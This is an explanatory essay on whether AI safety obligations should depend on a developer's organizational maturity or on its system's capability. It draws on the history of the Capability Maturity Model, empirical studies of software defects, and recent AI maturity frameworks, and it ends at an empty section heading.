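# Should AI safety obligations scale with organizational maturity or with system capability?

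## What maturity, capability and size mean, and what the question asks

AI safety obligations require companies that build AI systems to test them, protect them from theft and misuse, report what goes wrong, and sometimes hold a system back. Some obligations come from law, and others from policies that the companies publish and promise to follow. Whoever writes these obligations has to decide what they should depend on, which could be how well developed the company's processes are (organizational maturity) or what its AI system can do (system capability).

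Two hypothetical developers have equally capable systems, each able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software without human help. One developer has a security team that guards the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. It also has testers who look for dangerous abilities before release and written procedures for handling incidents. The other developer has forty staff and none of these safeguards. What safety obligations should each developer have?

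Perhaps the forty-person firm should owe less, because it has nobody to do the work and a long list of requirements might put it out of business. Perhaps it should owe the same, because its system can do the same damage. Or perhaps it shouldn't run such a system until it has built what the other developer already has.

### Obligations, triggers and stop rules

An obligation, or duty, is something a developer must or must not do under a law or its own published policy. A trigger is the fact that makes the obligation apply.

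What triggers an obligation is separate from what the obligation requires, though people often confuse the two. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that facts about the company should trigger rules for the most advanced AI. As an illustration, they offer a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They leave open what such a company must then do. Any trigger can be combined with any requirement. For example, a rule could start to apply when a company's spending passes a threshold and then require tests of each model, or start when a model passes a test of hacking ability and then require the company to vet its staff.

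Many triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity receives more scrutiny.

Many of the measures that obligations require are safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as protective measures intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Examples include protection of the weights, filters against misuse and limits on access.

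A stop rule forbids a developer to train, use or release a system until the developer has shown that the safeguards required for that system work. It goes further than most duties because it can end a project, not just add work to it. In May 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen AI companies had promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

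The companies' own policies have often been weaker than that promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy 10% on this point because it provided for an internal review before release but did not clearly commit to pausing development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

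### Organizational maturity

Organizational maturity is how far an organization defines, follows, measures and improves its processes, independently of particular individuals. The idea comes from software engineering. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) sets out five ordered levels, each with practices that an organization must have in place before appraisers will assign it that level. Such a set of levels is now called a maturity model.

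In their account, an immature organization improvises. It may have a written process, but nobody enforces it, and managers often cut reviews and testing when a project falls behind schedule. A mature organization teaches its process to new staff, follows it, and measures the quality of its products. Its practices also "endure after those who originally defined them have gone". This last property is perhaps the most telling for safety. A developer may have an excellent head of security and still be immature if its good practices would leave with her.

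Paulk and colleagues say that organizations at the lowest maturity level frequently produce software that works, though often late and over budget. They attribute these successes to the competence and "heroics" of the people involved. Such an organization cannot offer much assurance that its next project will go as well. Under this definition, a talented team with hardly any process could still build a very capable AI system.

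In the software model, "capability" describes the organization, specifically the range of results it can expect from following its process, whereas in AI policy the word describes the system.

### System capability

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as the things it can do and how well it can do them. These include abilities that ordinary users never see. Some appear only through elicitation, in which skilled testers work to bring them out, for instance with better instructions or extra software tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the same reasoning model also reliably does better on many tasks when it has more computing time to work on them. It therefore makes sense to speak of the capability of a system, meaning one or more models together with the software around them, as well as that of the trained model.

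All this makes capability hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* warned that success on a test depends heavily on which examples the testers choose. A developer with no testers, like the forty-person firm, could have a highly capable system without knowing it.

Capability is also only part of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan give examples of risks that no property of a model would reveal, such as a developer guarding a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, or failing to vet new employees, one of whom then sabotages its internal safety systems. Two identical systems can therefore pose different risks depending on the organization responsible for them, which is the main reason to consider maturity.

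### Why size, age and wealth are different things

An organization's number of employees and bank balance are poor indicators of its maturity, though they are much easier to observe than its processes.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is an example of a rich organization with immature safety processes. In June 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, was days away from what promised to be the largest stock-market flotation in history, as Сизов reported in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026), a Ukrainian news story. The following month the Future of Life Institute published grades that seven outside experts had given to nine leading AI companies, and xAI's overall grade was an F. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. It also found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's own risk thresholds to the decision whether to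 release a model.

The grades warrant some caution. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that they rest largely on public material, that xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk. A company that discloses little may have more safety measures in place than outsiders can see. The index also grades matters that have little to do with process, such as military use. A former engineer's lawsuit gives a hint of xAI's practices from the inside, but it is only an allegation. He claims that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, as Claims Journal reported in *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

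An example of a small but disciplined organization has to come from outside frontier AI. Keymind, a small software firm, worked on its processes for almost ten years, during which it reached and kept the highest level of the successor to the 1993 model.

Head count is no better a guide to maturity among AI developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observed in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might all count as relatively small by that measure. A year later, the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first, while xAI was one of three companies that failed. Technical skill can also mislead. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) contrasts a multinational bank that has established legal and model-risk functions with a large financial technology company that may have advanced technical ability but less formal documentation.

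Age is also a weak guide to maturity. Processes take years to build, so a very young organization is unlikely to be mature, but an old one may never have built them. Paulk and colleagues wrote that industry and government organizations had spent two decades on new software methods and were only then realizing that their basic problem was that they could not manage the work.

Calling one of today's AI developers "mature" does not mean it is excellent either. The highest overall grade from the Future of Life Institute was a C+. A year earlier, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on a review by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that had scored developers' published safety policies on 65 criteria. SaferAI found that even the companies that stress safety were nowhere near strong risk management. The better-organized developer in the opening example is mature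 compared with its neighbor, but possibly not by any other standard.

### Three readings of "scale with maturity"

The phrase "obligations should scale with maturity" can mean at least three things, and they pull in different directions.

One meaning is that duties grow as the organization matures. Under such maturity-scaled duties, a developer with few processes has a short list of basic obligations, and the list lengthens as it matures. The usual justification is proportionality, the idea that a rule should not require what an organization lacks the means to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a similar design, in which a trigger based on the number of employees reduces obligations for small companies that may lack the personnel to comply. It cites American workplace rules that partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs.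 That exemption depends on size, however. A rule based on maturity would depend on processes, so it would be as lenient toward a wealthy company without a safety team as toward a poor one.

People can also mean that a mature organization should face lighter oversight as it earns trust, with fewer inspections or fewer reports to file. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests something close to this: a developer that tests its product sufficiently before release and publishes a summary of the results could be exempt from certain mandatory reports. That exemption would reward specific conduct, so it is not quite a reward for maturity. Earned trust mostly affects how closely a regulator watches a developer. It doesn't determine what the developer must do, so a regulator could combine it with almost any set of duties.

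The remaining possibility, required maturity, is that the hazard of an activity determines how mature an organization must be before it may begin. Software contracting is an early case. The Software Engineering Institute began its maturity framework after a request to give the US federal government a way to assess its software contractors. One use that Paulk and colleagues describe is an appraisal in which a trained team identifies contractors qualified to do the work. A contractor that falls short risks getting no contract, rather than a less demanding one.

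The main alternative to all of these is capability-triggered duties, which depend on what the system can do, regardless of who built it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take this approach in their published safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes each policy as setting capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

Separating what triggers a duty from what the duty demands shows how these designs relate. Maturity-scaled and capability-triggered duties are rival designs because the first uses the organization's maturity as the trigger and the second uses the system's capability. Required maturity is a hybrid because it demands maturity in response to a hazard, which for AI would mostly mean the system's capability. The question therefore poses a real choice between maturity and capability only if "scale with maturity"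 means that duties grow as the organization matures.

### Where the designs disagree

The table shows what a developer would owe under each design for each combination of the two properties. Both properties are matters of degree, so the table's sharp divisions are a simplification.

| | More mature organization | Less mature organization |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable system | Maturity-scaled duties: the full set. Capability-triggered duties: the full set, with a stop rule. Required maturity: the developer may proceed while it keeps its processes up to the required level. | WIDEST DISAGREEMENT. Maturity-scaled duties: a few basic ones now, more later. Capability-triggered duties: the full set at once, with a stop rule. Required maturity: the developer may not proceed until it reaches the required level. |
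| Less capable system | Maturity-scaled duties: the full set, or close to it. Capability-triggered duties: few or none. Required maturity: the developer may proceed, since the required level is low. | Maturity-scaled duties: a few basic ones. Capability-triggered duties: few or none. Required maturity: the developer may proceed if it meets a low minimum. |

Scaling obligations with maturity and scaling them with capability lead to largely the same result when a mature developer has a highly capable system, which brings heavy obligations, and when a less mature developer has a modest system, which brings light ones. The results differ for a mature organization with a modest system, such as a large bank that has built a simple customer-service chatbot. Under maturity scaling, the bank would face requirements that its chatbot would never trigger under capability scaling. In this case, the choice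 mainly affects the cost of compliance.

The forty-person firm is in the cell where the designs differ most. With maturity-scaled duties, it could release its system after meeting a short list of requirements. Capability-triggered duties would hold it to everything required of its better-organized competitor, and it could release nothing until its safeguards worked. Required maturity would also delay release, but the firm would have to prove something different. To satisfy a capability-triggered stop rule, it might hire outside testers, rent secure computing facilities, and show that this one system was adequately protected. A maturity requirement would make it show that the organization itself, not just a few gifted people in it, could be relied on to do such things again.

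## Process maturity in software engineering, and what it achieved

Software contractors have worked under maturity models since the late 1980s, long before anyone wrote one for AI. This has given researchers time to check whether organizations that rose through the levels also produced better software, and critics time to see how a rating can mislead.

### A contracting problem

*Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell, 2000) recounts that the US Department of Defense lost money and time in the early 1980s because it misjudged which contractors could develop software. *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (Humphrey, 1992) cites an unpublished review of seventeen major defense software contracts. Their schedules averaged 28 months and slipped by 20 months, and no project finished on time.

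The Software Engineering Institute opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1984 as part of the department's response. In 1986 the Air Force asked the institute for a consistent way to identify the most capable software contractors. Staff from the institute and from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, started work that November. They built on a maturity framework that Watts Humphrey had just brought from IBM, where his group had adapted a five-stage description of how companies take up quality control. In 1987 they released a short account of the framework and a questionnaire of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are code and test errors projected and compared to actuals?" The full Capability Maturity Model (CMM) followed in 1991, and the revision described here in 1993.

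Curtis, one of the model's authors, writes in *A Mature View of the CMM* that Humphrey began by trying to understand why some IBM projects succeeded and others failed, and that screening bidders for government contracts was a later application. The purpose of an appraisal matters because an organization that wants to improve has good reason to show appraisers its problems, while a bidder has good reason to hide them.

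### The five levels

Level 1, "Initial", has no requirements. An organization is there simply because it has not reached level 2.

At level 2, "Repeatable", every project has basic management. Plans draw on the results of earlier projects, someone controls changes to the requirements, and managers notice when work falls behind, but projects may still work in different ways. At level 3, "Defined", the whole organization trains its staff in one documented process, which each project adapts to its needs. At level 4, "Managed", the organization measures its process and products and sets numerical targets for both. At level 5, "Optimizing", it uses those measurements to find the causes of defects, and tries new methods on a small scale before spreading them.

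Each level above the first consists of key process areas, which are clusters of related activities with stated goals. Of the eighteen areas, six are at level 2, seven at level 3, two at level 4 and three at level 5. Project planning, for example, belongs to level 2, peer review to level 3 and defect prevention to level 5. An organization reaches a level only when it meets every goal of every area there, so excellent peer reviews cannot make up for a missing training program. The model describes what an organization should do but lets it choose how.

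When the institute published the model, the top levels were mostly theoretical. Paulk and colleagues called levels 4 and 5 "relatively unknown territory" and said they had defined these levels largely by analogy with other industries. In Humphrey's data from 59 software sites, gathered between 1987 and the start of 1992, most projects were at level 1 and no site had reached level 4 or 5.

Organizations move up the maturity levels slowly. According to Paulk and colleagues, the step from level 1 to level 2 can take several years, and each later step usually takes about two. Humphrey thought that organizations could sometimes move surprisingly fast if their need was great enough and they broadly agreed on the solution. Still, if a rule required an AI developer to reach level 3 before running a dangerous system, the system might no longer be new by the time the developer qualified.

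### One practice, level by level

To illustrate the levels, suppose a project has six weeks left before its delivery date and ten weeks of testing still to do.

At level 1, the manager will probably cut the testing. A forceful manager may refuse, but that protection disappears when the manager leaves.

At level 2, the conflict is less likely to arise, because the schedule is based on how long similar projects took and the people doing the work agreed to it beforehand. If the team skips planned tests anyway, quality-assurance staff check its work against the plan and report any problems the team will not fix to senior management.

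By level 3, a project has written criteria for when testing may begin and when it is complete, so the team cannot declare it finished just because time has run out. Colleagues also review the design and code during development, which leaves fewer defects for testers to find.

At level 4, the organization knows roughly how many defects testing usually finds in a product of a given size. If a project has found a third of that number, managers can ask whether the code is unusually good or the testing was less thorough than usual. At level 5, the team also traces defects to their causes, changes how it works so that fewer reach testing, and shares what it learned with other projects.

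It thus becomes steadily harder to cut testing without anyone noticing. But the CMM contains nothing like a stop rule. No goal at any level forbids senior managers to release a product before testing is finished, so even a level 5 organization could knowingly do so.

The example also shows why the institute advised against skipping levels. Paulk and colleagues encouraged level 1 organizations to borrow useful practices from higher levels, such as peer reviews, but warned that practices without the right foundation fail "at the very point they are needed most – under stress". Curtis observes that peer reviews are among the first things dropped when a project gets an absurdly short schedule. He says experienced consultants introduce them once management can protect them in a crisis, whatever the organization's official level. An AI developer could likewise copy a competitor's testing procedure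 in a week, but would need much longer to build a management that follows the procedure when a rival is about to release.

### How appraisers assign a level

An appraisal begins with the questionnaire. A trained team uses the answers to decide what to investigate, visits the site to interview staff and read documents, and then judges whether the organization meets the goals in each area.

Humphrey distinguishes assessments from evaluations. An assessment is meant to produce a plan for improvement. A team made up mostly of the organization's own employees interviews fifty or more people, and the results stay confidential. An evaluation is closer to an audit, and is done by outsiders whom a government buyer sends to inspect a bidder. Because the project the buyer wants to commission does not exist yet, the outsiders examine a few of the bidder's current projects and assume the next one will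 resemble them.

Paulk and colleagues acknowledge that two maturity appraisals of what looks like the same organization can differ because the appraisal teams defined "the organization" differently or sampled different projects. A rating earned by one division of a large company need not apply to another. For an AI developer, it would matter greatly whether appraisers looked at the team that maintains the customer website or the one that trains the newest model.

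### What the model leaves out

Paulk and colleagues say the CMM omits several things they consider crucial to a project's success. It does not cover expertise in a particular field of application, recommend specific technologies, or advise on how to select, hire, motivate and keep competent people. The questionnaire included a section on tools and technology, but according to Humphrey, appraisers left those answers out of the rating.

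None of the eighteen areas specifically addresses physical hazards, misuse or theft. Planning and quality assurance can help with safety, but an organization could satisfy all eighteen without considering whether anyone might get hurt.

The model's practices are also those of large firms doing government contracts, and other organizations have to adapt them. Curtis says its designers did not intend it for advanced research laboratories or "the garages of software startups". A frontier AI company may have some features of both.

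### What the studies found

Early evidence came mostly from companies' own reports. Agrawal and Chari note in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* that a Motorola software unit that rose from level 2 to level 5 cut its defects from 890 to about 126 per million lines of code, counted in a standardized way. Even if accurate, such reports may mislead, because companies whose programs failed have less reason to publish.

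Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, studied thirty products from one large information technology firm. Products developed at higher maturity had higher quality. The extra discipline took work, but the firm saved more work by having fewer mistakes to fix, so on balance it needed less time and effort.

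Agrawal and Chari studied only the top of the scale, with 37 projects from four level 5 organizations. Earlier research had linked cost, duration and quality to many factors, including product complexity and staff skill. In these projects, only software size still had a detectable effect. They conclude that the biggest benefit of high maturity is predictability. That is plausible, but a sample of 37 projects could easily miss a real effect of staff skill. Their predictions were also much less accurate for quality, missing the number of defects by about 49% on average, compared with about 12% for effort and duration.

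In the most detailed study, *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter followed one organization for twenty years while it built a large inventory management system and rose from level 1 to level 5. Of the 7,545 defects recorded, testers found 6,190 before the customer accepted the software, and users found the other 1,355 afterwards. A defect counted as severe if it crashed the program or made an important function fail, and as minor if it only caused inconvenience or looked wrong. The developer and the customer checked each other's classifications.

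Harter and colleagues used these records to estimate how likely a detected defect was to be severe at each maturity level. For a project of average size, complexity and clarity, the estimated share of severe defects among those testers found during development fell from about 64% at level 1 to 53% at level 5. Among defects found in use, it fell from 80% to 26%. The table gives their estimates for projects half a standard deviation above and below the average on each property.

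| Type of project | Severe share of development defects, level 1 → level 5 | Severe share of defects found in use, level 1 → level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| More complex | 65.84% → 45.38% | 82.99% → 17.39% |
| Simpler | 61.33% → 60.19% | 76.69% → 36.87% |
| Larger | 68.85% → 44.26% | 81.24% → 20.03% |
| Smaller | 58.10% → 61.27% | 78.69% → 33.23% |
| Clearer requirements | 64.00% → 46.62% | 77.84% → 23.63% |
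| More ambiguous requirements | 63.21% → 58.98% | 82.01% → 28.92% |

During development, maturity made a big difference to large and complex projects but hardly any to small and simple ones. This makes sense, because three programmers writing a simple tool can keep one another informed over lunch, while three hundred working on connected parts need a process to do so. The finding supports asking for more maturity as systems become more complex.

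These percentages are shares of detected defects, so they can fall even when the number of severe defects does not. If testers find 30 severe and 20 minor defects in one product, and 30 severe and 37 minor ones in the next, the severe share drops from 60% to about 45%. Harter and colleagues point to earlier research in which the total number of defects also fell as maturity rose, so an increase in minor defects probably doesn't explain their results. The shares alone cannot rule it out, however, and they exclude defects that nobody found.

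The development figures also depend heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw data, maturity had almost no correlation with the severity of development defects. The relationship appeared clearly only after the researchers allowed for size, complexity and ambiguity and let the effect of maturity vary with them. They had good reason to adjust, because the organization tended to take on more complex work as it matured, but a result that depends on adjustment deserves less confidence than one visible in the raw data. Defects found in use did have a modest negative correlation with maturity before adjustment.

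All this evidence comes from a single organization building a single system. That design kept many things constant, including the programming language, and the researchers found no significant effect of team experience or staff turnover. But other things may have improved alongside the process over the twenty years. Harter and colleagues also cite a different result at Hewlett-Packard. After nine years of process improvement there, the density of defects had fallen by a factor of six, but critical and serious errors had fallen by a factor of only 2.5. The less serious defects evidently declined faster, the opposite of the pattern in the inventory system.

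### From good process to safe product

Together, these studies support the view that mature organizations tend to produce software with fewer and often less severe defects. Concluding that a product is safe because its developer has a high maturity rating requires two further assumptions, and either can be false.

An organization with a mature process may not follow it on a given project, as a famous failure of the period suggests. IBM's project to build a new air traffic control system for the Federal Aviation Administration went badly wrong. In *The Immaturity of CMM*, an attack on the model, Bach (1994), a process specialist at the software company Borland, reports that a member of a government audit team told him IBM had scored high on maturity. Curtis doesn't dispute the score, but replies that IBM's own officials attributed the trouble to bypassing many of the company's standard processes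 to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule.

Curtis offers this as a defense of process, and in a sense it is, since the project suffered when people abandoned the process. But this would have done little to reassure a buyer who had relied on the rating, because maturity was supposed to keep schedule pressure from overriding the process. A regulator who accepted a maturity rating from an AI developer would face the same risk in a race between companies, where the pressure to take shortcuts is greatest on the most important systems.

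IBM may not have been unusual. A 2004 analysis in *CrossTalk*, a defense software journal, reviewed 23 assessments of defense programs and found that nine in ten programs had shortfalls in carrying out their processes. By then the Defense Department had been paying increasing attention to process for fifteen years. Programs in trouble may be more likely to be assessed, so the proportion across all defense programs could be lower.

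The remaining assumption, that software with few defects is safe, may not hold. Harter and colleagues define a defect as a flaw that causes a system to fail to perform its function. An inventory system that loses records has a defect, but an AI system that finds and exploits flaws in other people's software, like the forty-person firm's, may be performing its function perfectly. Its danger depends on who can use it and for what, which defect counts do not measure. A mature process could also help with these risks, but only if someone has decided to include them in it.

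### Ratings, paperwork and the critics

The most persistent complaint about the CMM is that appraisals reward organizations for producing the right documents. The institute shared some of this worry. Paulk and colleagues regretted that people too often treated the questionnaire as "the model", when its purpose was to start an inquiry into how an organization worked. In *Capability Maturity Model, Version 1.1*, a shorter account of the 1993 revision, Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) explain that they replaced "requires that" with "typically specifies that" in many places so that readers would not treat what followed as a checklist.

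Organizations had a reason to care about their maturity level, because contracts could depend on it. In *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, an update of their 1991 criticism, Bollinger and McGowan (2009) point out that the early evaluations assigned a level from 85 yes-or-no questions. They call this an "astonishingly sparse" basis for a label that could bar an organization from bidding on federal contracts. Humphrey and Curtis (1991) had answered the original criticism in *Comments on 'a critical look'* by pointing to the instructions that the Software Engineering Institute gave its evaluators.

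Humphrey gave a fuller defense a year later. He wrote that the questionnaire answers only tell evaluators where to look, and that the evidence they then look for is very hard to fake. An organization that controls changes to its software has review procedures, approval documents and the minutes of many meetings. It is hard to fabricate these records convincingly without such controls, and evaluators quickly noticed the few attempts. This is a fair argument against crude fraud, but nobody would have a record of the attempts that succeeded.

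Bach's objection goes further, because it applies even to honest organizations, whose documents may not reflect how they work. A skilled team may have effective practices that it has never written down, which appraisers who look for documents will miss. An organization may also write an official process that is too simple to be useful, while its staff quietly follow a better one. Bach also describes "level envy", in which reaching the next level replaces the aim of working better.

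Curtis concedes much of this last point. He recalls executives of respected companies repeating the slogan "Level 5 by 1995!" and says that under such pressure an assessment turns into an audit in which "the answers are canned". He blames the way organizations used the model, whereas Bach thinks any scheme with numbered levels has this problem. Bamberger (1997), who had helped write the CMM, came close to agreeing with Bach in practice. In a published conversation with him, Bamberger recommended ignoring the levels and ratings altogether and using only what was helpful in the rest.

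If organizations pursue maturity levels even when they gain only prestige or a contract, they would have a stronger motive to influence their rating once legal duties depended on it. If the law required maturity, a developer would want to look more mature than it is. If duties instead increased with maturity, it might prefer to look less mature, which is easier because a company can always decline to write things down.

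In his most quoted argument, Bach reckons that Microsoft, Apple and Borland, all successful companies, would have rated level 1, the same as a failed startup. He argues that a scale that rates them the same is based on a misunderstanding of what makes software organizations work, and that forcing such companies up to level 2 might destroy the inventiveness they depend on. Curtis replies that most of the personal computer software companies of the early 1980s had since disappeared, and that the survivors were notorious for late and faulty products. One large company promised only that its software would work "substantially" as described for 90 days. Curtis says customers put up with this because each failure usually affected one person at one desk. Both men may be right. Bach shows that a company can be inventive and rich without a mature process, but inventiveness and wealth are not evidence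 that its products are safe.

Bach and Curtis also disagree about the evidence. Bach says the success stories could equally show that people do better when they work together toward almost any goal, and that only a controlled comparison with other approaches could settle the question. Curtis would have welcomed an experiment but had found few companies willing to be in the control group, since their shareholders would object to placebo improvements. The later studies by Harter and his coauthors did not settle the question either, because they compared CMM levels with one another and not with a different way of improving.

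In a 1999 postscript, Bach softened his position a little. He considered the CMM "useful and benign" as a list of issues worth attention, but harmful when people adopted it as a philosophy. He had never denied that it might suit its original purpose of evaluating government contractors, which he said he knew nothing about.

Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) replaced the CMM in 2002, but the dispute over ratings continued. Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues (2007) write in *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* that government buyers had unrealistic expectations of what a supplier's claimed level could do for them. Many defense programs were asking bidders for a level although no department policy required one. CMMI is still in use and now has a separate domain for safety. ISACA, the professional association that now publishes the model, advises government buyers in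 its *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) to request the findings and a performance report from a bidder's latest appraisal along with the rating. This advice is also sensible for anyone considering a rule based on maturity levels.

### When nobody can fully say what the system should do

Another result that bears on AI is that the severe share of development defects fell less with process maturity when requirements were unclear. Harter and colleagues used a five-point scale of ambiguity, ranging from projects whose developers are also the users and know exactly what they want to projects whose requirements are ambiguous, incomplete and changing fast. When requirements were clearer than average, the severe share fell from 64% at maturity level 1 to 46.62% at level 5. When they were more ambiguous, it fell only from 63.21% to 58.98%.

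The likely reason is that reviewers and testers check the design and the program against the requirements. If the requirements are unclear about what the software should do, they can follow every step carefully and still approve the wrong thing. Harter and colleagues therefore advise managers to both clear up ambiguities with the customer and improve the process, because each makes the other more valuable.

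The pattern did not hold for defects found in use. The share that were severe fell steeply whether or not the requirements were clear, and the small difference between the two cases was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). Harter and colleagues suggest that quality built in early may have carried through to the finished product and outweighed the effect of ambiguity. Their data support the claim that ambiguity weakens the benefit of process before delivery, but not the claim that process is useless for unclear tasks.

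AI systems present a different kind of difficulty. A customer can usually explain what an inventory report should contain, but no customer can list everything that a general-purpose AI model should and should not do in response to any possible request. The developer may also discover some of the model's abilities only by eliciting them after training. Discussing requirements will not remove that uncertainty, which is far greater than the uncertainty in a slightly vague specification for inventory software. If the pattern from software development still holds at that level, a regulator could learn relatively little from a developer's maturity about how its model will behave.

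A developer's process maturity would tell the regulator more about the safeguards around a model than about the model itself. A developer can specify exactly who may copy the weights, which tests must be complete before release, and whom to call when something goes wrong. These are ordinary organizational tasks with clear requirements, and the evidence from software engineering applies best to them.

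Paulk and colleagues also saw some value in maturity for systems without precedent. They wrote that new technology makes results more variable even in a well-run organization, but that mature practices expose problems earlier, sometimes early enough to abandon a hopeless project before spending more money on it. The equivalent for an AI developer would be noticing a dangerous ability while the system is still in the laboratory, though the developer would still need a reason to stop.

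## Maturity models for AI and the case for duties that follow maturity

Most maturity models for AI descend from the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) credits the CMM with the ordered levels that later models copied. Technology companies and consulting firms wrote many of the AI versions, and organizations use them voluntarily. A regulator could still use one to decide which duties each developer has, so it matters what these models measure and who does the measuring.

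### Four maturity models for AI

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends ways to find, measure and reduce the harms of AI systems, but it has no maturity levels. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to add them. Its questionnaire has 60 statements in nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems." An evaluator from inside or outside the company scores each statement or topic from 1 to 5 and cites evidence for the score.

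The score combines three ratings. Coverage is the extent to which the company follows NIST's recommendations on a topic. Robustness is whether trained staff do the work routinely, under company-wide policies and with enough time and money. Input diversity is how widely the company consults people inside and outside it. A low rating earns one point, a medium rating two and a high rating three. A total of three points gives a score of 1, four or five gives 2, six or seven gives 3, eight gives 4, and nine gives 5.

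Suppose a company's trained staff test for security problems on a fixed schedule but check for only some other risks, and consult nobody outside the engineering team. The company rates high on robustness, medium on coverage and low on input diversity, which gives it six points and a score of 3 for measuring risk. If it then consulted customers and civil society groups thoroughly, it would have eight points and a score of 4, even if its system were no safer.

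Dotan and colleagues score processes rather than results, partly because they think organizations should decide what concepts like fairness mean in their own setting. They admit that a company could therefore look mature while doing harm. They expect the framework's voluntary status to limit gaming, an advantage it would lose if legal duties depended on the score. They also warn that evaluators using the current guidelines would probably score very differently.

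Newer maturity models deal with AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) presents the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which has five levels and covers twelve areas of governance. Acharya's main concern is "agent sprawl", in which a company loses track of its agents. Some do the same job as others, some no longer have an owner, and some gradually gain permissions that nobody meant to give them.

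Acharya tested the model in 750 simulation runs covering five business scenarios at each of the five levels. Simulated companies at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at level 1. But whoever writes a simulation has to decide how governance affects incidents, so such results largely reflect the writer's assumptions. They do not show that an appraiser could tell a real level 4 company from a real level 2 company. Acharya offers the model as a roadmap, with no obligation to reach any level.

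Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023) are more cautious about the use of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, which they developed from interviews and focus groups with 90 specialists and practitioners. The model has five levels (Latent, Emerging, Developing, Realizing and Leading) for each of 24 dimensions, which range from leadership and culture to how teams measure risks. Senior leaders and team members both rate their own organization, and Vorvoreanu and colleagues take disagreement between them as a sign that the organization has room to improve.

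As in the CMM, an organization must satisfy everything at one level before it moves to the next, but unlike the CMM, the model gives no overall level. Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise against averaging the dimensions because, for example, reaching level 5 in tools matters less than reaching it in leadership and culture. By contrast, *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) assigns each level 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points and takes the mean. Vorvoreanu and colleagues also tell readers to treat the model as a map, not as "a measurement tool for punitive purposes". A regulator who used it to assign duties would probably have to ignore both pieces of advice. A later conference paper on the same 24 dimensions, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), describes them as only an initial step toward a maturity model.

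Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, propose a model that could stop a release. A developer receives scores out of 100 for three things: how well it foresaw failures and misuse, whether it can trace each safety limit to a documented reason, and how it will monitor the system in use. These scores count for 35%, 35% and 30% of an index. In their example, scores of 82, 88 and 79 produce an index of 83.2, which is above the 80 required for release. The index falls to zero if automated tests find that the system crosses any red line, such as helping to create biological hazards. The lead safety engineer, an oversight board and the chief compliance officer must all sign before release.

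The index also places the organization on one of five levels, from "Reactive Chaos" to "Dynamic Synchrony", and organizations at levels 1 to 3 must not release anything for high-stakes use. The levels don't fit the index well. Level 4 runs from 61 to 85, so a developer with a score of 70 would be at level 4 and still unable to release its system. Each score also covers only one AI model, so a developer with two models could be at two levels. The scheme is a nonbinding proposal, but any company that adopted it would have a stop rule, which the CMM never had.

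Even this model only partly accounts for what the system can do. Its red-line tests examine the system itself, but the required score is 80 whether the system is weak or powerful. Dotan and colleagues adjust their questionnaire to a system's stage of development, and Vorvoreanu and colleagues acknowledge that good practice varies with the type of system. Neither model, however, requires more maturity for a more capable system. The kinds of sprawl Acharya describes concern the number, ownership and permissions of agents, not their abilities.

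Bosch and colleagues come closer. After interviewing eighteen senior practitioners in fields such as defense, banking and telecommunications, they gave up the single ladder they had used in earlier work. They now rate eight dimensions separately and do not assume that higher is better. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an organization's safeguards should match the authority it gives its AI, because too few are dangerous and any excess gets in the way. But authority is different from capability. A company can give a highly capable system very little authority, but a thief who copied the system's weights could ignore that limit.

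### Scores for frontier developers' safety policies

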